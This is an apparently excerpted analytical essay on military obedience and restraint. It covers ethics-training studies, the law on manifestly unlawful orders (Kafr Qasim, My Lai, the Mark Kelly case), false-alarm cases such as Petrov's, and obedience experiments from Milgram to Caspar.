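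Warner and colleagues had no control group because they could not randomise in a war zone, and they could not follow individual soldiers because the forms were anonymous. Violence in much of Iraq was also falling at the time. They reply that in the 2007 survey, soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq behaved worse, so they would have expected the brigade's behaviour to worsen without the training. That is reasonable, but soldiers may also have given the answers they knew were expected, since their sergeants had just spent an hour explaining that they must report misconduct. The training probably did some good, but probably less than the table suggests.

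The same study examined which soldiers mistreated people. Those who screened positive for PTSD had about four times the odds of reporting mistreatment, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for combat exposure and other factors. Each extra point on a combat scale from 0 to 45 raised the odds by about 7 percent, so ten points roughly doubled them. These estimates are rough because only 28 soldiers in the sample admitted to this kind of mistreatment. In an essay in *Engaged Leadership* (Warner, 2011), the study's lead author contrasts the study's result with the view that PTSD leads to misconduct, which he attributes to Shay. *Battlefield ethics training* also points out that the cause could run either way, with stress leading soldiers to commit violations or violations causing the stress.

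A more basic limit of the surveys, for the argument about extreme readiness, is that they did not measure readiness. Combat exposure includes being ambushed and handling human remains as well as shooting, so a soldier can have a high score because other people tried to kill him. The link between combat and mistreatment is consistent with the argument, but it is equally consistent with frightened, angry and exhausted people behaving badly. Warner's essay also names low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training were to blame.

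### Drill that teaches soldiers not to shoot

Armies train soldiers both to fire and to hold their fire. In a shoot/don't-shoot drill, some figures hold a rifle, while others hold a phone, a shovel or a baby. The trainee has to hit the armed ones quickly and leave the rest alone. If the drill works, he fires faster at armed targets and gets better at sparing unarmed ones. Training would then raise readiness and restraint together, and the third premise would be false for the kind of training that good armies use.

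Some laboratory evidence suggests that the ability to hold fire is a skill instructors can train separately, and that it need not decline as shooting improves. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll et al., 2007), police officers and members of the public played a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. The officers were both faster and more accurate, though they had chosen the job and may have differed from the public before any training. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that people who shot simulated civilians had difficulty stopping a response they had already begun, and that practice at withholding responses reduced the number of civilians they shot. Neither experiment involved killing anyone, and people may find it much easier to be careful in a game.

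Another reason to build restraint into the drill is that, according to Police1, many shootings are over before an officer could have thought consciously about what to do. If deliberation comes too late, the remaining choice is whether to train a fast reaction that distinguishes a gun from a phone. Soldiers develop fast reactions in any case. Glendenning, recalling a combat tour, writes that daily patrols and repeated firefights created a "battlefield muscle-memory" and made actions instinctive.

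The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has suggested that military training can restore moral agency to people whose social circumstances had hindered its development. Redgwell, Beadle and Robson (2023) examine this suggestion in *Virtuous Leadership in Combat*. Their study of how British infantry leaders saw themselves helps explain what soldiers value, but it is a poor guide to whether they would hold their fire. Better evidence is scarce. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes the effect of scenario training on ethical decisions as under-researched, and cites the study by Warner and colleagues as a notable exception.

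The objection is good but incomplete. A drill with phones and rifles mainly addresses firing without orders. It may also help with failure to stop firing, if instructors sometimes make a target surrender halfway through. It does little about blind obedience, because the instructor decides which targets are hostile and the trainee learns to agree with him.

### Australia's special forces

Practising this kind of discrimination does not seem to be enough to make soldiers restrained. Special forces practise it more than almost anyone, yet in November 2020 Australia published the findings of a four-year inquiry into unlawful killings by its special forces in Afghanistan. The inquiry, led by Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, reported credible information about 23 incidents in which these soldiers had unlawfully killed people or had them killed, 39 people in all. It linked 25 current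 or former members of the Australian forces to these incidents and to two cases of cruel treatment. "Credible information" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court.

According to the inquiry, none of the killings was a doubtful decision made in the heat of battle. It described patrol commanders telling junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice called "blooding". It also described soldiers placing weapons or radios beside the dead to make them look like combatants.

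These men were not berserk, since people who plant a radio on a corpse know they have killed someone they should have spared and are thinking about the investigators. Their training had left them able to tell a prisoner from a fighter and to stop, but they chose not to use those abilities. The inquiry therefore counts against the claim that skill in telling targets apart is enough to produce restraint. However, it gives little support to the claim that extreme readiness to kill destroys the ability to respond. The inquiry put some of the blame on a "warrior culture" in the special forces, which is a matter of what soldiers admire and what their leaders tolerate.

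The young soldier who shot a prisoner on his patrol commander's instructions comes closest to blind obedience, one of the three failures. Even he may have obeyed because he wanted to belong to the patrol, not because he had become incapable of refusing. The inquiry also did not compare these soldiers with ordinary infantry who had been on as many raids and deployments, so readers cannot tell from it whether being elite made these crimes more likely.

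### A drug that removes hesitation

Real soldiers differ in many ways at once, so it helps to imagine a case in which only one thing changes. Suppose an army doctor has a pill that removes all of a soldier's hesitation but leaves his eyesight, intelligence, memory and opinions unchanged. Before he takes it he believes that he must not shoot children, and he still believes it afterwards.

That night he is watching a doorway during a raid when a small figure steps out with something in its hand. Without the pill, he would have taken a second to fire, and after half a second he would have seen that it was a boy with a torch. With the pill, he fires after a third of a second, before his values can affect what he does. The pill removed the hesitation that would have given him time to find out the facts, and this led to unordered fire.

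Now his sergeant shouts "cease fire". The drugged soldier has no hesitation about stopping either, and he stops faster than anyone else in the squad. Then the sergeant, who has lost a friend that evening, tells him to shoot the boy's father, and he does that immediately too. The pill has made him blindly obedient rather than impossible to halt, so whether he acts well or badly depends on whoever gave him the last order.

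A different pill might remove only the dread of killing and leave the pause for checking. A soldier on that pill could wait the full second, recognise the boy and lower his rifle without feeling much. He might be a better soldier than his frightened comrades. So the second premise holds for only some kinds of hesitation, and an argument that treats all "reluctance" as the same will be mistaken.

Even this milder pill faces an objection from the ethics literature on enhanced soldiers. In *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, Jessica Wolfendale (2008) argues that armed forces may use enhancements only if their personnel remain morally responsible agents. One of her reasons is that guilt and remorse matter for moral growth. A soldier who shoots the wrong person and feels nothing may be just as accurate the next day, but he has lost one of the ordinary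 reasons to be more careful.

Real drugs are much cruder, and their effects are hard to isolate. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan saw gunfire on the ground and asked for permission to fire. A controller told him to hold fire, but he declared self-defence and dropped a bomb, which killed four Canadian soldiers on a training exercise. His lawyers pointed to the amphetamines the Air Force had issued him against fatigue, and the Air Force denied that the drugs were to blame. Even without any drug, a tired pilot who believes he is under fire might ignore a controller.

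Whether an army could safely use the soldier on the stronger pill depends on where it sends him. In a tunnel that contains only armed enemies who are unlikely to surrender, his speed might save his squad. Such places are rare, and commanders often learn too late that they misjudged one. In a village he could do much more harm, and Warner warns in the essay that a single incident by a few soldiers can set back an entire coalition. Before sending him there, an officer would have to anticipate the boy with the torch and everybody else who might come through the door.

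## Which orders a soldier may and must refuse

The sergeant who told the drugged soldier to shoot the boy's father gave an order that every soldier has a legal duty to refuse. Most doubtful orders are harder to judge. A soldier must obey lawful orders, but he may have only seconds to decide whether an order is lawful, without a lawyer and without knowing what his commander knows.

### Four things called refusal

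*Disobeying an unlawful order* is the narrowest kind of refusal. The soldier refuses one order because it is illegal, but he still accepts his commander's authority and would obey the next lawful order.

*Using discretion* is not disobedience. A machine gunner under "weapons free" who holds fire because a distant figure might be a farmer stays within his orders, which permit him to shoot but do not require it. He loses that discretion if his sergeant points at the figure and tells him to fire.

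*Conscientious objection* is a refusal to fight in a war, even if every order in it is lawful. American forces will discharge members who sincerely object to all war, or move them to non-combat duties, but do not recognise objections to a particular war. German courts have been more generous. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. The court relied on his freedom of conscience and did not require him to oppose all wars.

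*Mutiny* is an attempt to override lawful military authority, for instance by agreeing with others to stop obeying orders. Ten soldiers who jointly refuse to shoot prisoners are not mutineers, because no commander has lawful authority to have prisoners shot. If they then lock up their captain and run the outpost themselves, they are probably committing mutiny.

Soldiers sometimes present a refusal to take part in a war as a refusal to obey a criminal order. Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army Reserve doctor, left her unit before the Gulf War of 1991 and argued that she had a duty not to take part in an illegal war. The highest American military court disagreed, holding that the duty to disobey covers only an order to perform "a positive act that constitutes a crime", and reporting to a medical unit is not a crime.

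### Presumption, test and defence

American military law presumes that orders are lawful. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026), a University of Pennsylvania group, sets out the rules in a court brief supporting Senator Mark Kelly, whose case is discussed below. According to the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the rulebook for American military trials, a soldier disobeys an order at his own peril. If he claims that the order was unlawful, his lawyers have to show it.

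The presumption does not apply to a *manifestly unlawful order*, one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding. American courts also call such an order "patently" unlawful. The test is objective, so a soldier cannot defend himself by saying that he never thought about the law.

The same test limits the defence of obedience. A soldier who commits a crime on orders has an excuse unless he knew the order was unlawful or an ordinary person would have known. So if a former military lawyer in a gun crew recognises an obscure violation, he may lose the excuse while the rest of the crew keep it.

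Some orders are unlawful, but not manifestly so, because few soldiers would notice the problem. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives the example of an order that the commander lacked the authority to issue. It argues that a soldier may obey or disobey such an order without incurring liability.

| The order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | Crime of disobedience |
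| Unlawful, but he does not know it and it is not obvious | He has an excuse | No crime, if a court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | He is guilty of the crime he commits | He has done his duty |

The middle row puts the soldier in a harder position than the Center's account suggests, because he does not know that his case falls there. The order looks lawful, and if he refuses it, he is betting that a military judge will later agree with him.

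### Nuremberg, Rome and Germany

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leaders of Nazi Germany, was stricter. Under its Article 8, superior orders could reduce a defendant's punishment but could not free him from responsibility. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated the rule as the fourth of its Nuremberg principles. It added the condition that "a moral choice was in fact possible to him", which may not be met if he was forced to obey at gunpoint.

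The fourth principle contains no test of manifest illegality. Read literally, it holds a soldier who could have refused responsible even if he reasonably believed the order was lawful. An American court at Nuremberg had taken a milder view two years earlier, in the Hostages trial of 1948. It reasoned that a subordinate lacked the wrongful intent that a crime requires if he did not know an order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

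Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows a defence of obedience on three conditions. The soldier must have been legally obliged to obey and must not have known that the order was unlawful, and the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The United States has not joined the treaty. Its own rule is similar, but it does not automatically exclude any category of order, and it applies to any offence a court-martial can try.

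Germany's Soldiers' Act imposes a broader duty to refuse. Section 11 forbids a soldier to carry out any order that would make him commit a criminal offence, whether or not the offence is obvious. If he obeys anyway, he is guilty only if he recognised the offence or it was obvious from the circumstances he knew about, so he must refuse some orders that he would not be punished for obeying. He may also refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose, such as painting the captain's house.

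### Kafr Qasim and the black flag

The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded the Sinai, the army brought the curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border forward to 5 p.m. Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police told his officers to shoot anyone outside after that time. The police told the village head of Kafr Qasim about half an hour before the curfew, when hundreds of villagers were still at work and could not have heard of it. Policemen stopped and shot villagers as they came home, killing nearly fifty people, including women and children.

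The policemen argued that they had followed orders. In 1958 a military court under Judge Benjamin Halevy convicted eight of them, including Malinki. Halevy wrote that unlawfulness flies "like a black flag" over a manifestly unlawful order, warning that it is forbidden. The illegality had to pierce the eye and revolt the heart, provided that the eye was not blind and the heart not corrupt. He excluded illegality that only legal experts would detect.

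The proviso matters because a policeman who despised the villagers might have felt no revulsion. Halevy's test depends on what a decent person would have seen, and the court had good evidence of that because officers at neighbouring villages had the same orders from Malinki but let people who returned late go home.

Halevy's black flag test helps a soldier recognise a massacre, but it is less useful for milder orders and doesn't help him judge proportionality. An order to demolish a house, hold a suspect for another week or fire into a street with a few civilians in it may be illegal without revolting anybody.

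The punishments were also much weaker than the judgment. Malinki was sentenced to 17 years in prison, but after appeals and reductions all the convicted men were free by early 1960. A separate court acquitted the brigade commander, Issachar Shadmi, of murder and fined him one coin, a token amount, for exceeding his authority over the curfew.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting an enemy battalion. They met no resistance and killed several hundred unarmed people. Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, ordered his men to round up villagers and shoot them, and he shot some himself.

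At his court-martial, Calley said that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied it, and another court-martial later acquitted him. The judge told Calley's jury of officers that even if Medina had given the order, it was no excuse if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful. In March 1971 the jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. He received a life sentence, but the authorities cut it to ten years, and he spent about three in custody, mostly under house arrest.

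On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that the test was too hard on less intelligent soldiers. They wanted to excuse anyone who obeyed an order unless its illegality was obvious to a person of the "commonest understanding". The Court of Military Appeals ruled in 1973 that Calley would lose under either test, since anyone would know that soldiers may not kill infants and unresisting captives. Chief Judge William Darden dissented. He thought the lower standard was fairer to soldiers in combat, who learn to obey at once. His concern is serious, because an army that drills men to act without thinking is partly responsible when they do. But a standard that depends on the least perceptive soldier would also excuse many who had not bothered to consider whether their orders were legal.

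According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Calley's is the only appellate case to have held that an order was patently unlawful. In a 1986 case, the same court said that an order to keep driving a heavy vehicle with bad brakes through a congested area appeared patently illegal, but it did not find that anyone had given such an order. The Center's count omits the boards of review, the lower military appeal bodies of the time, which had already rejected obedience to orders as a defence in cases where Americans killed captives in Korea and Vietnam. The decisions are still few, and most concern killings that no competent lawyer would defend, so they offer little guidance to a soldier given a less extreme order.

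Some of Calley's men refused. Robert Maples, a machine gunner, testified that he refused Calley's order to fire on people in a ditch, an order he needed no legal training to recognize as wrong.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was flying over My Lai when he saw bodies and realised that American troops were shooting civilians. He landed between a group of soldiers and some villagers hiding in a bunker, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers, and got other pilots to fly the villagers out. He also reported the killings to his superiors, who then ordered a halt. Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill villagers, so a court would have had to judge his threat to fire as defence of other people rather than as refusal of an order. The Army awarded him a medal for bravery in 1998, thirty years later.

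### A house the gun crew cannot see

Suppose an order gives an artillery crew the map coordinates of a house 12 kilometres away and describes it as an enemy command post. The enemy staff left yesterday, and two families have moved in.

An ordinary person would see nothing wrong with the order, because it would be lawful if the description were correct. If the crew fire and kill the families, they have an excuse and probably lack the intent that a war crime requires. Any blame belongs mainly with the people who had to verify the target.

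The order may even have been lawful. The law of war judges an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time, so an officer who made all feasible checks and was still wrong may have broken no rule. If one gunner refused on a hunch and turned out to be right about the families, a court-martial could still convict him of disobeying a lawful order.

The case changes if the loader drove past the house that morning and saw children in the yard. If there is time, he should tell the officer. Telling him may make refusal unnecessary, because the officer has a duty to suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the house is a home. The officer's reply may also reveal a fact the loader was missing. If the officer says a drone has watched the family leave, the loader has to decide whether to believe him. If the officer says he doesn't care about the children, the order is clearly illegal.

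American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The administration says the boats carry drugs, but the people who launch the missiles usually cannot check the cargo, and they cannot settle whether the country is legally at war with traffickers. Cole (2026) reported for CNN, in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, that the commander of US Southern Command was among those who questioned the strikes' legality. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors is much easier to judge, and the Pentagon's law of war manual uses it as an example of a clearly illegal order.

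In other cases the soldier knows the facts but can't tell whether the order is lawful. In June 2025 President Trump ordered 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service during protests in Los Angeles. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) recounts that the federal appeals court for the region first sided with him. In October 2026, after the Supreme Court had ruled in a similar case from Illinois, a divided panel concluded that he had exceeded his authority. The judges took 16 months to reach that conclusion, so a Guard member could hardly have been expected to reach it in an afternoon. Guard members also had no duty to refuse, because reporting for duty is not in itself a crime.

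### The soldier's bind

In 1995, Army medic Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. A court-martial convicted him and gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and the highest military court upheld the conviction in 2001. The judges treated the order's lawfulness as a question of law, so his sincere belief that it was illegal did not help him.

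An American soldier cannot protect himself from punishment by always obeying orders or by always refusing them. If he wilfully disobeys an officer's lawful command, he risks up to five years in prison in peacetime and death in wartime. If he obeys an order to murder someone, he risks a life sentence.

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence if he reasonably believed it was lawful, but American law generally gives him none for refusing a lawful order that he reasonably believed was unlawful. A soldier who is unsure and wants only to avoid prison would therefore do better to obey. German law protects refusal slightly more. A soldier who wrongly believed that an order violated human dignity may escape responsibility for refusing it if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to use legal remedies instead.

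This arrangement is defensible if most doubtful orders are lawful, since armies would work badly if every doubt stopped an attack. But when soldiers make mistakes, most of the harm falls on the people they are aiming at.

### "You can refuse illegal orders"

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a 90-second video addressed to military and intelligence personnel. They were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." Another speaker said that personnel *must* refuse them. The video came out while courts were considering the Guard deployments and officials were questioning the boat strikes, but the six did not name any specific order.

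Trump accused them of sedition, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the Pentagon investigate only Kelly. According to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*, Hegseth explained that Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and so remained under its jurisdiction. Kelly sued after Hegseth censured him on 5 January 2026, started a review that could lower his retired rank and pay, and warned that he might be prosecuted if he continued.

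Federal prosecutors also tried to indict the lawmakers, but a grand jury in Washington refused on 10 February. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the censure and the review while the lawsuit continued. In the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Preliminarily Blocks Military Disciplinary Measures Against Senator (and Retired Navy Captain)* (2026), Leon accepted that the armed forces may restrict what active-duty members say, but he found no case that extended those restrictions to retired officers. He thought them even less suitable for a senator whose committee oversees the military.

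The government's case depends heavily on context. In his censure letter, Hegseth accused Kelly of a pattern of statements from June to December 2025, calling lawful operations illegal and counselling troops to refuse related orders. At the appeal hearing on 7 May, the government's lawyer compared the video to a wink and a nudge. Judge Karen Henderson was concerned that Kelly had also told reporters he would have refused to fire a second time at a boat already destroyed. The government relies on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged enlisted men not to fight in Vietnam. According to States Newsroom's *Limits on speech rights for military retirees at issue in Sen. Kelly* (2026), the government also argues in its brief that retired officers can still undermine discipline and that Kelly's committee seat gives him unusual influence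 over the troops.

Kelly's lawyers reply that he repeated settled law and never told anyone to refuse a particular order. Two of the three appeal judges seemed to agree, and noted that the service academies teach the same rule. Law&Crime reports that the government's lawyer, pressed by one of them, conceded that Kelly never says "disobey lawful orders" in the video. The doctor in *Parker*, by contrast, was on active duty and told soldiers at his own post which duty to refuse.

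Kelly's sentence stated the law accurately. The statement that troops "must" refuse illegal orders was too broad, since in American law the duty covers only manifestly unlawful ones. Lucas (2026), in *Judge Weighs in on War Department Censure of Sen. Mark Kelly*, points out that the six gave no clear definition of "illegal". This is a fair criticism of the video as advice, because a young soldier who watched it would not learn that courts presume orders to be lawful, or that he could go to prison for an honest mistake. But the government's argument requires the video to have told soldiers to disobey lawful orders, which is very different from giving them incomplete advice.

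On 10 November 2026 the House of Representatives voted narrowly to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to committee, which effectively killed them. One article accused him of retaliating against Kelly. *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* reports that the appeal was still pending then. Kelly kept his rank and pension under Leon's order.

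## Why armed forces want people who can refuse, and how often people do

Armed forces have good reasons to want people who can refuse orders, even though few commanders enjoy being questioned and the law gives little protection to a soldier who misjudges which order to refuse. Some of these reasons are legal and moral, and others are about winning battles and not starting wars by mistake.

### Preventing war crimes

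A commander who wants prisoners shot usually has to find somebody to shoot them, and anyone he asks might refuse. Minow, in *Living Up to Rules*, gives an example from Budapest in 1945. More than 60,000 Jews remained in the central ghetto, and Adolf Eichmann had ordered a massacre. The Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg warned the SS general August Schmidthuber in a message that he would see Schmidthuber hanged as a war criminal if he went ahead. Schmidthuber backed down, and the people in the ghetto survived. Historians disagree about who deserves the credit, but on Minow's account the prospect of punishment made a general disobey.

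Minow doubts that the threat of trial would work as well on ordinary soldiers. Schmidthuber was personally warned when the Soviet army was already in the city, so he had good reason to expect a trial. A private gets no such warning and is trained to comply and to conform with his unit. Minow also argues that serious abuses now result less often from explicit orders, which a soldier could refuse, than from lax supervision, tacit encouragement and stress. She would keep the duty to refuse, mainly as a symbol of individual responsibility. To prevent atrocities, she puts more hope in changing what commanders do, for instance by making legal advice part of daily operations so that ordinary soldiers don't have to work out the law alone.

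### Discipline and honour

The usual objection is that an army will fight badly if its soldiers question orders. Minow quotes the military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers, who points out that orders in battle often have to be instantaneous, with no time for "discussion or attention by committees".

The legal scholar Mark Osiel thinks that armies can be both restrained and effective. According to the description of his book on the textbook site SlugBooks, he wants realistic training, with a larger role for military lawyers, that builds on soldiers' own ideals of martial honour instead of relying on the threat of prosecution. A soldier who believes that good soldiers don't shoot prisoners doesn't have to check every order against the law. He can obey nearly all orders immediately and refuse the few that would disgrace him.

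Osiel also has a legal reason for not relying on the test of manifest illegality. In the article *Obeying Orders* (1998), he writes that courts look for irregular procedure, moral gravity and a clear legal prohibition, and that these criteria often conflict. An order to starve a town could be a grave wrong and still come through the proper channels. The publisher's summary of the book that followed (1999) adds that since Nuremberg, superiors have expressed criminal orders through "winks and nods". A soldier who has learned to recognise only explicit criminal orders may miss a hint that a soldier with a strong sense of honour would find repugnant.

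Osiel's proposal is weak where it relies on honour, because honour depends on what a unit admires. The Australian special forces had plenty of professional pride, and some of their patrol commanders allegedly made new members kill a prisoner to join the group. The proposal therefore needs leaders who teach the right kind of honour. The study of ethics training in Iraq suggests that leaders can change soldiers' attitudes somewhat, but it did not measure whether the brigade fought better or worse afterwards.

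### Orders that no longer fit the facts

Armies also want subordinates who will depart from an order when the situation has changed. Under *mission command*, commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, and let subordinates decide how. The German army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, and American and British doctrine now recommend it.

Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river. The lieutenant arrives and finds the enemy wading across a mile upstream, and his radio doesn't work. If he follows the purpose of the order rather than its wording, he will move his platoon instead of guarding a bridge the enemy isn't using.

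Grimal and Pollard open *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* with a remark Admiral Jacky Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, made in 1915: "Any fool can obey an order." Fisher was angry with Captain Pelly, who commanded a battlecruiser at the battle of Dogger Bank. After a confusing signal, Pelly and the other captains had turned to finish off one crippled German ship while the rest of the German squadron escaped.

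But mission command is a much narrower freedom than the right to refuse. The lieutenant leaves the bridge because he shares the captain's aim. If the captain's aim were to kill the villagers, a lieutenant who understood it and showed initiative would be more dangerous. Initiative can also lead to shots that obeying an order would have prevented. The F-16 pilot who bombed the Canadians in Afghanistan had heard the controller tell him to hold fire, but he trusted his own judgment.

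### False alarms

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they would have only minutes to respond if it was. The two countries were on very bad terms because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with Americans on board less than four weeks earlier.

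Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had thought the chances that the attack was real were about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov treated a machine's report as evidence that could be wrong. He had no missiles and nobody ordered him to fire any, so the common description of him as the man who refused to launch is wrong. Nobody can know whether he prevented a war, because his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Petrov thought another officer might have passed the warning on, because his colleagues were professional soldiers used to following orders and he had a civilian education.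 That is only his opinion, though in experiments people often accept a machine's advice too readily.

Vasily Arkhipov's case is closer to a refusal. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal that it should surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard. After consulting him and the political officer, Savitsky calmed down and surfaced.

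Orlov's account describes a consultation, not the vote of the popular version, in which Arkhipov was the only one of three officers to say no. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. Arkhipov's own account puts the danger slightly later, when American aircraft flew low over the surfaced submarine and fired, which Savitsky could have taken for an attack. The evidence is good enough to show that having a second senior officer aboard helped, but not that his veto alone prevented a nuclear war.

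The same independence could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's report would have used up some of the few minutes his country had to respond. Armed forces that want officers to doubt warnings have to accept that risk, which is probably worth taking when the alternative is a nuclear war started because a warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles.

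### Armies that governments use against citizens

The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, writes in *Refusing Unlawful Orders* that Americans rely on service members to refuse unconstitutional or illegal orders. Citizens have a stronger interest in such refusals than their rulers do, because a president or dictator who orders troops to shoot protesters needs the troops to obey.

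On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and killed about forty. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again, killed their commanding officer, and went to neighbouring barracks to win over other regiments. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and the Tsar abdicated three days later. The soldiers' training had not changed overnight, so willingness to refuse is not a fixed trait that some people have and others lack. Their refusal was also a mutiny and involved a murder, which helps explain why commanders fear refusal even of terrible orders.

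A refusal in China had much less effect. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, received an oral order to send his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. He refused to lead them. The authorities replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His soldiers went without him, and on the night of 3 June they were among the troops who shot their way into the city. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand.

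Soldiers who refuse orders do not always side with the citizens or the law. In March 1920 rebel troops marched on Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government, and General Hans von Seeckt declined to send the army against them. The ministers had to flee, and a general strike defeated the rebels. An army that chooses which orders to follow can protect a democracy or abandon it, depending on whom its officers sympathise with.

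### Nuclear launch crews and Major Hering

Armed forces also punish refusal and select people who are likely to comply, most plainly in nuclear launch crews. In an underground bunker, two American officers compare the codes in a launch order with codes from a locked safe, and turn their keys if the codes match. They can verify this way that the order came through the authorised channel, but not whether the president is sane, whether he has been misled, or whether the attack would be lawful.

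In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training as a missile launch officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. Hering said he was willing to do his duty but wanted to know what checks there were on the president. The Air Force replied that a launch officer did not need to know. In 1975 it discharged him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership", ending a career of more than twenty years, although he had never refused an order.

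The Air Force had a serious argument. Nuclear deterrence works only if an enemy believes that crews would launch, and an enemy who expected them to hesitate might be tempted to strike first. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so crews have no time to investigate. They also know far less about the situation than the president and his advisers, so they are badly placed to judge whether an attack on the United States has begun.

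But this only explains why launch crews should not check the president's judgment. Hering wanted to know who did check it, and American law doesn't require anyone else's consent before a president orders a launch. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then led the American nuclear forces, said publicly that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and then look for lawful options. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on who the general is and whether the president listens.

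### Milgram and later obedience experiments

Nobody can count how often soldiers refuse, because many refusals leave no record. A soldier may aim high to miss, pretend his radio is broken or quietly talk his sergeant out of an order. Psychologists have instead studied obedience in the laboratory.

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the man protested and eventually fell silent. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. When Milgram placed each volunteer beside two actors who quit partway through, only 4 of 40 continued to the end.

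Later experimenters stopped the procedure earlier to spare the participants. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70 percent of his participants were ready to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* describes a version with ten buttons, in which 17 of 20 participants pressed them all. Another 20 expected to swap places with the victim afterwards, and 18 of them pressed all ten. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of expecting retaliation, but probably not one strong enough to make most people stop.

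These results are an unreliable guide to how soldiers behave. Some of Milgram's volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and Gina Perry and colleagues found in his archive that those who thought the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Soldiers face prison for refusing a lawful order, which should make them more obedient than volunteers who can walk out. But soldiers, unlike Milgram's volunteers, are taught that they have a duty to refuse some orders. The variation with the two actors is probably the most useful for armies. It fits what happened in Petrograd, where refusal spread from one barracks to the next.

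### Orders, training and the sense of agency

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied why people obey such orders, while trying not to deceive them. In her experiments, pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes the method in detail.

Much of this work concerns the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own action. Researchers measure it indirectly by having a participant press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later and estimate the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, found signs of a weaker sense of agency when an experimenter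 gave the orders than when participants chose for themselves. In a later study, *Only giving orders?*, the social status of the person giving the orders made no difference.

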